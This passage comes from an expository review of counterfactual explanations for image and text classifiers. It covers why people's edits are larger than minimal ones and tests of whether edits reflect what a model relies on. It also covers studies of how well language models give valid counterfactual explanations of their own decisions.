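The simplest explanation for larger edits is that people cannot see or describe the smallest ones. If so, they should be content with small edits that are easy to see and describe. The film reviews fit this explanation, because changes to words are visible and people's edits were about as small as the algorithm's. The feeding game also fits, because every change was easy to see and the closest alternatives seemed to work better.

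The digit study contains evidence that poor perception of gray levels cannot be the whole reason. Delaney and colleagues asked some students for the smallest possible changes, and those students drew less than the others did with the same digits and the same pen. The others must therefore have drawn more than the smallest repair they could see. Poor perception could still explain why even the students who tried to make small changes altered more than the minimal algorithms did.

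### People may draw on prototypes

Someone who repairs a 5 may have a typical 5 in mind and make the drawing more like it. The sampling formula gives a possible mechanism, because replacing unusual values with common ones makes a drawing more typical. If so, people should correct whatever looks odd, including oddities that have no effect on the program, and they should change atypical drawings more than typical ones. People's edits were close to the prototypes that Delaney and colleagues computed, which fits this account, as does the finished pizza.

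People's density scores fit the prototype explanation less well because they were lower than those of two algorithms, though averaging may have lowered them. The film reviewers' edits are harder to reconcile with prototypes, because the reviewers left most of each review unchanged instead of writing a typical favorable one. But they were instructed to do this, so their edits show that people can set a prototype aside, not that they never use one.

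The prototype account could also explain the tendency to add. If nine helicopter doodles in ten have rotor blades, the formula with *s* at 0.7 gives a probability of 0.27 for adding missing blades. It gives the same probability for removing an odd extra scribble if nine doodles in ten lack one. People who rely on prototypes should therefore erase as well as add, depending on what is wrong with the picture, while people with a general preference for adding would leave the scribble and draw something else. The study used unfinished doodles, which gave participants plenty to add, so its results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

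### People may want all the causes

An edit that changes only one thing may seem incomplete as an explanation. Domnich and colleagues describe a study by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday phenomena that combined several causes, such as policy, demographics and behavior for a social trend. Participants tended to find an explanation incomplete until it mentioned every salient cause, even when the added causes were not factual. Domnich and colleagues also cite a finding that doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes, and they suggest that a counterfactual with a single change might seem too shallow.

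If people want complete explanations, we would expect them to keep editing after the label has changed and to prefer counterfactuals that alter several features. Some ratings support this, since people judged explanations that mentioned more features to be more sufficient. But when choosing between loan plans, people more often picked the one with fewer changes. The rotor blades also don't fit this account particularly well, because they are a single part, however many pixels they cover.

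The inference from many causes to many changes is also weak. A complete explanation of the fire mentions both the match and the oxygen, but removing either one would have prevented the fire. Preventing an outcome requires changing every cause only when each would have been enough by itself, as with the bacon and toast in the alarm example. Quillien and Lucas also start from the observation that people usually pick out one cause from the many that contributed, which weakens the inference further. Zemla and colleagues' participants judged explanations of broad phenomena rather than single events, which may account for the difference.

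"Complete" can also mean that the stated change is enough to alter the outcome whatever the input's other features are. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* calls this strong validity. Its example is a classifier that recommends an outing based on the weather and a friend's favorite activity. On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading gets the cinema. If she liked skiing, she would get the mountain, but only because it is freezing. On a mild day, a skier gets the cinema too. If the day were hot, she would get the beach whatever she liked. Both edits change one feature, but only the change to hot weather is enough in every case, so wanting this kind of completeness is no general reason to prefer a larger edit.

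### People may have a different goal

In the journal version of their paper, Delaney and colleagues use "explanation goals" to explain why people and algorithms diverge. One such goal may be teaching, since participants in their task edited the images to help the program learn. A search for the smallest change is not designed to do that.

A good teacher would avoid an example that only just counts as a 5. If teaching explains the large edits, people should make much smaller edits when they only need the program to accept a single image, and feasible ones when they are advising an applicant. This prediction fits a theory by the psychologists Neal Roese and Kai Epstude, summarized by Kuhl and colleagues, that people imagine alternatives partly to guide what they do next. The film reviews also fit the prediction, because their editors were making test cases near the boundary between two labels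 and kept their changes small.

The results of the feeding game fit poorly with the idea that teaching requires examples far from the boundary. In the game, the model was in effect teaching people, and the closest counterfactuals seemed to work better than more distant ones, although the distant ones were not particularly typical either. The digit study can't test this idea because both groups of students were trying to help the program.

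Researchers can also easily invent goals after the fact, by saying that people who made large edits were teaching and people who made small ones were testing. The account only predicts edit size if the experimenter sets the goal in advance.

### An experiment to separate the reasons

The four reasons can operate together. For example, a person who wants to teach a program might do so by drawing a prototype. An experiment could still separate the reasons if its drawings were designed to do so. Suppose each drawing is of a helicopter that the program labels a mushroom. The helicopter has no rotor blades or landing skids, and adding either would correct the label. It also has a square cabin, which looks odd but does not affect the label.

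Participants would use a brush that can make faint changes as well as black lines. Half of them would also see the program's label update as they worked, next to a magnified view of everything they had altered. Within each half, some would have the goal of teaching the program to recognize future helicopters, and others of getting this one drawing recognized. The reasons predict different behavior:

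| Reason for larger edits | Effect of the live label and magnified view | Second missing part | Square cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes are hard to see | Edits shrink to faint smudges | Left out | Left alone |
| Prototypes | Little effect | Added | Made rounder |
| Wanting all the causes | Little effect | Added | Left alone once it proves irrelevant |
| Teaching the program | Smudges only for the single drawing | Added only when teaching | Made rounder only when teaching |

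The last two columns matter most for participants who can see the label, because those who can't see it have no way to know that one part is enough or that the cabin is irrelevant. Some drawings should also contain an extra scribble that causes the error, so that erasing is the obvious repair. Including these drawings would test whether people add because something is missing or because they generally prefer adding.

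The experiment would need more people than the digit study. Delaney and colleagues chose groups of 21 to have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations). With the same kind of test, detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would require about 50 people per group, or roughly 200 for the four combinations of goal and display.

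## Tests of whether an edit shows what the model relies on

Experiments with people can show which edits they make, learn from and like, but not whether the model responds to what people see in those edits. The main objection to semantic edits is that their designers choose units that make sense to people, while the model may use patterns people do not notice. Adding rotor blades would then show why a viewer calls the doodle a helicopter, but not why the model does, as with the imagined classifier that only measures ink in the top rows.

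Spanos and colleagues think that assuming a classifier shares people's concepts is an even bigger problem than adversarial edits. One reason to agree is that people can tell an adversarial edit leaves something unexplained, because the two pictures look the same but get different labels. When an edit removes a car, people believe they have understood the classifier, even if it doesn't use the concept of a car.

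However, Browne and Swift argue that an edit without meaning explains nothing. A faint change to 784 pixels may match the classifier's behavior exactly without helping the viewer understand it.

A small edit can also be unfaithful. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* points out that a classifier's output can have local irregularities that don't represent how it behaves in general, and a search for the nearest change is likely to find one. Its example is a portrait on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to a combination of unrelated pixels would change the classification, but a larger edit that clearly changes the mouth would be more informative. The paper also argues that an ugly picture that reveals the right feature is better than a beautiful one that doesn't.

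A faint edit can describe how the model behaves at one input, but an edit meant to describe its general behavior must be both understandable to people and true of the model. Sometimes no such edit exists because the model relies on a pattern that has no name, and then the offered concepts do not explain the decision.

### A test for a single edit

We can often find out whether a model responds to a named part by making the change in several ways. For the doodle, two extra versions would separate the explanations:

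| Change to the doodle | Label if the model detects blades | Label if it measures ink in the top rows |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor blades added | Helicopter | Helicopter |
| Blob of equal size in the same place | Mushroom | Helicopter |
| Blades added, whole drawing moved down | Helicopter | Mushroom |

The first row is the usual validity check, which doesn't distinguish the two models. The second controls for the size and location of the edit, and the third changes the pixels while keeping the meaning. An experimenter would have to repeat the test on many doodles, since a single one might be unusual. Real classifiers will often fall between the two columns.

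For photographs, the difficulty is making the change without also changing something else. Researchers have only recently had image editors good enough to try.

### Removing objects until the label changes

Spanos and colleagues tested classifiers that decide from driver's-seat photographs whether a car should stop or move. For each "stop" photograph, their method, V-CECE, finds the "move" photograph with the most similar list of objects, as measured by the WordNet path lengths described earlier. The differences between the two lists become a list of edits, such as removing a car or replacing a tree with a streetlight.

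An image editor then makes the edits one at a time. A detection program finds the object, a segmentation program outlines it, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaints the outlined area and a small margin around it. The classifier labels the new picture after each edit, and editing stops when the label becomes "move" or the list runs out.

Spanos and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the edits. In the first, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose each next edit based on the current picture. The second ordered edits by how often each appeared on the lists for that classifier. The third combined these, ranking the edits proposed for the particular scene by the overall scores.

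They describe the full list of edits as guaranteed to change the label. The guarantee holds for the real photograph that the list came from, which the classifier already labels "move", but not for the repainted original. DenseNet, a convolutional image classifier, kept the old label in 11% to 15% of the sequences even after the last edit. A method with access to DenseNet's internals succeeded 99.9% of the time, often with subtle edits. DenseNet's decision is therefore easy to change, but harder to change by altering objects.

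In the survey that followed, 31 participants saw an original scene and its numbered sequence of edits. They marked the step at which "stop" should become "move", or chose "None of the above". They also judged whether the picture had severe visual flaws.

| Classifier | Edits until the model switched | Edits until people switched | Pictures people judged sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
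| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

The first four are ordinary image classifiers trained for this one decision. The Claude models are general language models that accept pictures, and they received the question in words. In one scene, the first edit removed the car blocking the road. People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to "move" after that edit, while DenseNet switched only after six. By then, the edits had also removed a stretch of pavement and a building and left a halo in the picture.

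Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models understand these scenes in a way compatible with people and that the ordinary classifiers do not.

### Why people always seem to switch earlier

The design makes people appear to switch earlier than any model. A sequence normally ends when the model switches, so participants can mark only that step or an earlier one. Someone who would have needed more edits can only answer "None of the above", and Spanos and colleagues don't explain how they counted those answers in the averages.

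If they left them out, the bias could be large. Suppose that after each edit a person who hasn't yet switched does so with probability *h*, and the model does so independently with probability *m*. The average of the recorded human answers is then

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-h)(1-m)}$$

If both probabilities are one half, the person and the model would each need two edits on average. But the survey would record 1.33 for the person and 2 for the model. These figures are close to the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

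A rough correction based on the published averages puts the number of edits people would have needed at about 1.8 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sequences, where the model needed 2.19, and about 3.1 on DenseNet's, where the model needed 5.22. The correction is rough because people and models react to the same car, so their answers aren't independent. It suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly differed from people, and that DenseNet differed, but by less than the table implies.

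The scenes in the survey also seem to have exaggerated the contrast. Across all the driving scenes, EfficientNet needed about 4.0 edits on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking about 4.1. In the survey, they needed 5.96 and 4.33.

On a second collection, of everyday scenes such as bedrooms, the ordinary classifier needed about 2.5 conceptual edits and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed between 2.7 and 3.0. This result does not fit a general rule that convolutional networks need more of these edits than language models do. There was no survey for these scenes.

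### Different concepts or poor editing

Even if the gap between DenseNet and people is real, it has at least two possible explanations. DenseNet may not base its decision on the car ahead, or it may use the car but fail to recognize the repainted patch as empty road because the edit left smears and blurred edges. People know what the editor was trying to do and can ignore such flaws. A language model trained on a huge variety of pictures may also handle them better than a network trained on one kind of photograph.

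The ratings of picture quality don't settle this. Participants found about 40% of DenseNet's final pictures visibly flawed. (The paper's text gives the flawed share as 59.7%, but its table and appendix show that this is the share without flaws.) Longer sequences have more flaws because each edit adds some, so poor pictures may be a result of DenseNet needing more edits as well as a cause. If DenseNet changes its prediction because of a halo or a smear, the last edit doesn't explain the change.

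Sham edits, which cut out the blocking car and paint the same car back, could distinguish between the two explanations because they leave similar traces without changing the meaning. Pairs of real photographs, showing the same street with and without the car, would avoid editing altogether. A classifier that still predicted "stop" for a real empty road would not be using the car as people do.

The Claude models also had some help in the comparison. Their instructions said that the decision depended on the car's surroundings and asked them to pay attention to "the semantics that define each class", whereas DenseNet had to learn what mattered from labeled examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also ordered some of the edits and decided where to place new objects. This doesn't seem to have helped it much as a classifier, because it needed more edits with its own ordering (3.10) than with the combined one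 (2.44).

Spanos and colleagues also checked whether the same kinds of edits kept appearing on each classifier's lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common edits removed cars, poles, streetlights and people, while the ordinary classifiers' edits followed no clear pattern. But Claude 3 Haiku's highest importance score was 0.23, the same as DenseNet's, compared with 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Haiku's lists also often removed roadside vegetation, which has little to do with whether a driver must stop.

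Spanos and colleagues call their survey modest in size and scope, and say they have not yet measured how much participants agreed about the same picture. The systems they used are also old: Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and the newest Claude model in the study from February 2025. A current editor would leave fewer flaws in the pictures, so repeating the study with one would help show how much of DenseNet's gap came from those flaws.

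### Changes that nobody asked for

Image generators can also cause the opposite error, in which an edit changes the label for a reason other than the change it is described as making. Spanos and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Stable Diffusion adds a blob resembling a bus and the classifier's label changes. A viewer would conclude that the bus mattered, although the classifier may have reacted to a shift in the distribution of pixel values. Repainting changes texture and sharpness as well as content, and some editing tools slightly alter the whole picture.

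One safeguard is to measure where the picture changed. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, built such a check into a test of models that answer questions about images. A detector and a segmentation program mark the object that the edit was supposed to affect. After aligning the two pictures, the check marks each pixel as changed or unchanged, based on differences in color and local structure, and computes

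$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M}\Delta(p), \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|\overline{M}|}\sum_{p \notin M}\Delta(p)$$

*M* is the marked region plus a small margin, |*M*| is its number of pixels, and M̄ is the rest of the picture. Δ(*p*) is 1 if pixel *p* changed and 0 otherwise. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the region changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. The researchers retry failed edits once and discard those that fail again.

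These limits are loose. In a picture of a million pixels with a target covering 100,000, an edit could pass with 10,001 changed pixels inside the target and 269,999 outside it. The check also ignores changes below its thresholds, so it would miss a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Its results matched two human annotators' judgments of whether an edit was valid in 90% and 95% of 128 cases, which is good evidence that it catches visible mistakes. But people can't see a faint pattern either, so the match doesn't show that the check would catch one.

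Another approach is to try the edited picture on a second classifier. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design* trains a copy to imitate the original classifier from a different random starting point. If a change exploits an accident of the original's weights, it will probably not fool the copy. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, report two scores based on this idea. The non-adversarial flip rate is the share of all attempted pictures for which both classifiers change their answer:

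$$\text{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(\tilde{x}_i)=y']\;\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{copy}}(\tilde{x}_i)=y']$$

Here *f* is the original classifier, *x̃ᵢ* is the edited version of picture *i*, *y′* is the new label, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The non-adversarial rate has the same numerator but divides by the number of edited pictures that changed the original classifier's answer. If 90 of 100 edited pictures change that answer and 45 of those also work on the copy, the first score is 45% and the non-adversarial rate is 50%.

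The 2025 paper shows that methods with similar validity can differ widely in how often their changes carry over to the copy. It added a small copyright tag to portraits so that the tag correlated with smiling and the classifier could learn to rely on it. DiME, the diffusion method introduced earlier, changed the classifier's answer for 88.5% of portraits, but only 12.4% of those changes carried over to the copy. The paper's own method, SCE, changed the answer for 94.0% of portraits, and all of those changes carried over.

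However, the copy can be wrong in both directions. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningless pattern can fool every classifier trained on the same data. In their own comparison, for example, SCE had the highest non-adversarial flip rate, 96.5%, on portraits labeled by whether the person is blond, yet often painted masks and textures on the faces.

An edit that fails on the copy may still accurately show what the original relies on. If one classifier treats a speck in the corner as a sign of blond hair, an edit that adds the speck shows a real fault in that classifier, even though no copy shares it. The score therefore measures whether similarly trained models share a reason. That is useful to someone who wants to know what models learn from the training data, but an engineer responsible for a single model should also look at the edits that failed to transfer.

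### Repairing the model as a test

Bender and colleagues give most weight to a different kind of evidence, which is whether the edits help to correct the model. A teacher, either a person or a more reliable classifier, inspects each edited picture that changed the label. If the edit altered only an irrelevant feature, such as the background, the picture goes into the training data with its original label. After retraining, the researchers measure accuracy on real photographs in which the irrelevant feature no longer goes with the class. The gain is the share of the remaining error that disappears:

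$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where *A* is the accuracy averaged over the combinations of class and irrelevant feature. An improvement from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%.

An invisible pattern should score badly here, because training on it teaches the model nothing about backgrounds or hats. On the blond portraits, SCE's edits produced a gain of 23.4%, compared with 35.5% for the new method, DiDAE, although DiDAE's non-adversarial flip rate was much lower, at 58.9%. SCE did better on a simpler set of drawings of squares, with 90.6% against DiDAE's 77.0%. SCE's result for the portraits comes from a single run, and both methods have the same first author.

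DiDAE also comes close to a direct test of named edits. It uses a large vision model to turn a photograph into a list of numbers, moves that list along one of thousands of directions, and turns the result back into a picture. It counts a direction as verified for a picture only if the edited picture changes the classifier's answer and, when run through the vision model again, shows the intended shift along that direction.

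Bender and colleagues tried this on a fireboat and lifeboat classifier with a known fault: they had filtered its training pictures so that a jet of water revealed which kind of boat was shown. The method ranked the water jet first. A simplified model of the classifier predicted 444 label changes for the water-jet direction, of which 109 happened in the finished pictures and 92 passed both checks. A direction that a labeling program had named "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted changes, 309, but only four passed. Without the checks, an engineer would have spent time on a feature that hardly affected the classifier.

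After retraining on the directions judged irrelevant, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on boats without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on boats with one. This would be expected if the model had been relying on the water jet. The teacher, the paper's first author, knew which fault to look for, but the final accuracy does not depend on anyone's opinion of the pictures.

The method also found that a classifier of railway cars seemed to rely on tracks. The edited pictures showed that the classifier responded to a view down a receding line, sometimes with no railway car in it, so "tracks" was a poor name. Many of these edits rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails, so an edit can pass both checks and still change too much for anyone to tell which part was responsible.

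A gain is also weak evidence about any single edit. Bender and colleagues note that a few good examples may be enough to repair a model on simple data, so a method could score well even if most of its edits were useless.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

You can ask a language model to explain its answer by giving a counterfactual. The model writes the edit in ordinary words, so it is easy to read, and the only doubt is whether it would change the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a way to check this exactly in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

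The researchers gave seven models small tables described in words. In one, the model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000. The other tables covered house prices and heart disease. The income table had 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 possible people, few enough to ask the model about every one. Its answers mapped its decision boundary completely, so the researchers knew the smallest edit that would change each decision.

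After each prediction, the model had to change the description so that it would have answered differently. The researchers looked up the prediction it had made for the altered description in a separate conversation, where it could not see its earlier answer. They measured the distance between the two descriptions by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over the features. They called any distance beyond that of the smallest valid edit the excess.

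When the models could edit freely, 97.14% of their edits to the income data were valid, but the edits were much larger than necessary. Edits by OpenAI's o3 were valid on all three tables but had average excesses of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. On the income table, an excess of 0.16 equals changing a person's age by 25 years more than necessary.

The researchers then asked the models for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it. Average validity on the income data fell to 36.30%, with wide differences between models. The edits that worked were close to minimal, partly because a tiny change can only succeed if the original was near the boundary. Even so, no model found the smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any table.

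A large valid edit shows little about what a model relies on, because the same edit would be valid for many different models. When asked how a house could be worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Any model that predicts higher prices for larger houses would probably put that house above $1.5 million too. The edit doesn't show whether area matters more than bathrooms, or how much more area would have been enough.

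A small invalid edit is worse than a larger valid one, because it makes the explanation false. Mayne and colleagues describe a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 whom a model puts at high risk of heart disease. Suppose the model would switch to low risk at 128. If it gives 110 as a pressure that would have changed its answer, the explanation is true and places the boundary somewhere between 110 and 135. If it gives 131, the explanation wrongly places the boundary between 131 and 135. A doctor who relied on it would expect a low-risk prediction at 131, where the model would still predict high risk.

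A language model's large edits may reflect uncertainty about the decision boundary rather than a preference for large changes. The same may be true of people's large edits when they can't see how a classifier responds.

### Why the models misjudge the boundary

One of three explanations Mayne and colleagues considered was that the model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, which would leave it no fixed boundary to find. They tested this by rewording the income question 50 times for the open model Llama 3.3. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should not treat a single run as definitive, because language models can respond differently to the same input. The rewording test partly addresses this concern, but it covers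 only one model and one table.

Another possibility is that the models could not calculate the distance. When they had to pick the nearest of four houses, the models trained to reason step by step were right at least 98% of the time, while the others were right 58% to 72% of the time. Poor arithmetic may therefore have held back some models, but not o3, which made no mistakes on this task.

The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own behavior. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no explicit attempt to do so. The model often referred to the boundary of some external model that it could not examine. Telling it to predict its own answer for each candidate edit raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%. The researchers suggest that models don't learn this skill because training never rewards them for predicting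 what they would answer in another conversation.

An explanation can still be useful if it doesn't locate the boundary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and concludes that models' explanations of themselves do help. This is compatible with the results on minimal edits, because someone who reads that a larger house would have changed the answer learns the direction in which size affects it. They can then predict the model's answers for very large and very small houses, though not for those near the boundary.

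Ding and colleagues more directly tested the reasons that models give for their answers about images. They asked six models a question about an image and had each explain its answer, then edited the evidence that the explanation mentioned and asked again. In one case, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

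A model could keep its answer and still pass if other evidence supported that answer, but it failed if it still cited what had been removed. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was consistent in 60% of cases, and the others in 44% to 57%. A failure may mean that the model never used the strings, or that it failed to detect the change in the new picture. The score also depends on the language model that extracts the stated reasons and judges the responses. Replacing that model lowered Gemini's score from 60% to 54%.

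*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses three measures for text: whether the edit changes the model's own prediction, how close it stays to the original, and how much it overlaps with the words that people marked as reasons. The first and third measures should be kept separate. If a model judges film reviews by their star ratings while people mark the adjectives, a faithful edit will change the rating and therefore score low on overlap.

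### Checking an edit before showing it

A model that can't predict its own answers could still try out edits and check how its answers change. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes one such method, iFlip. A language model edits a text, and the classifier labels the result. If the label hasn't changed, the language model receives feedback and tries again, stopping at the first edit that changes the label. Compared with three other methods that use language models, iFlip raised the share of valid edits by 78.8% in relative terms, but its edited texts were 4.95% less similar to the originals on average.

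Results differ greatly between tasks, which the average does not show. With a version of Llama 3.3 and written feedback, iFlip changed the label of 99.6% of film reviews, compared with 92.4% for a single direct request. Its edits also stayed slightly closer to the originals. For news articles, iFlip raised the success rate from 41.6% to 90.0%, but similarity to the originals fell from 0.71 to 0.53. Changing a sports story into a business story may require replacing most of its content.

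Most of the improvement seems to come from checking and retrying. A smaller language model succeeded on 58.5% of film reviews with one direct request, on 96.4% when it could try repeatedly without feedback, and on 98.4% with written feedback. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further revisions sometimes undid a valid edit. Three people rated edits of ten articles and preferred iFlip's, but this sample is too small to show much about readers in general.

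The classifier in these experiments was BERT, a separate and much smaller language model, so iFlip does not show that language models have learned to explain themselves. But the same loop would work if a model wrote edits to explain its own predictions, as long as each check took place in a new conversation. The loop would prevent the invalid edits that Mayne and colleagues found, but it would not make the edits minimal, since a model could still begin with the largest possible house and stop there. To find the boundary, the loop would have to continue after the first success, moving back toward the original until the label reverted and keeping the last version that worked.

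The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on the leading models of late 2026. More capable models were not reliably better at the task among the seven tested, so we can't assume that general progress since then has solved the problem. The experiment would be easy to repeat, because a complete map of the income table takes only 1,920 short questions.
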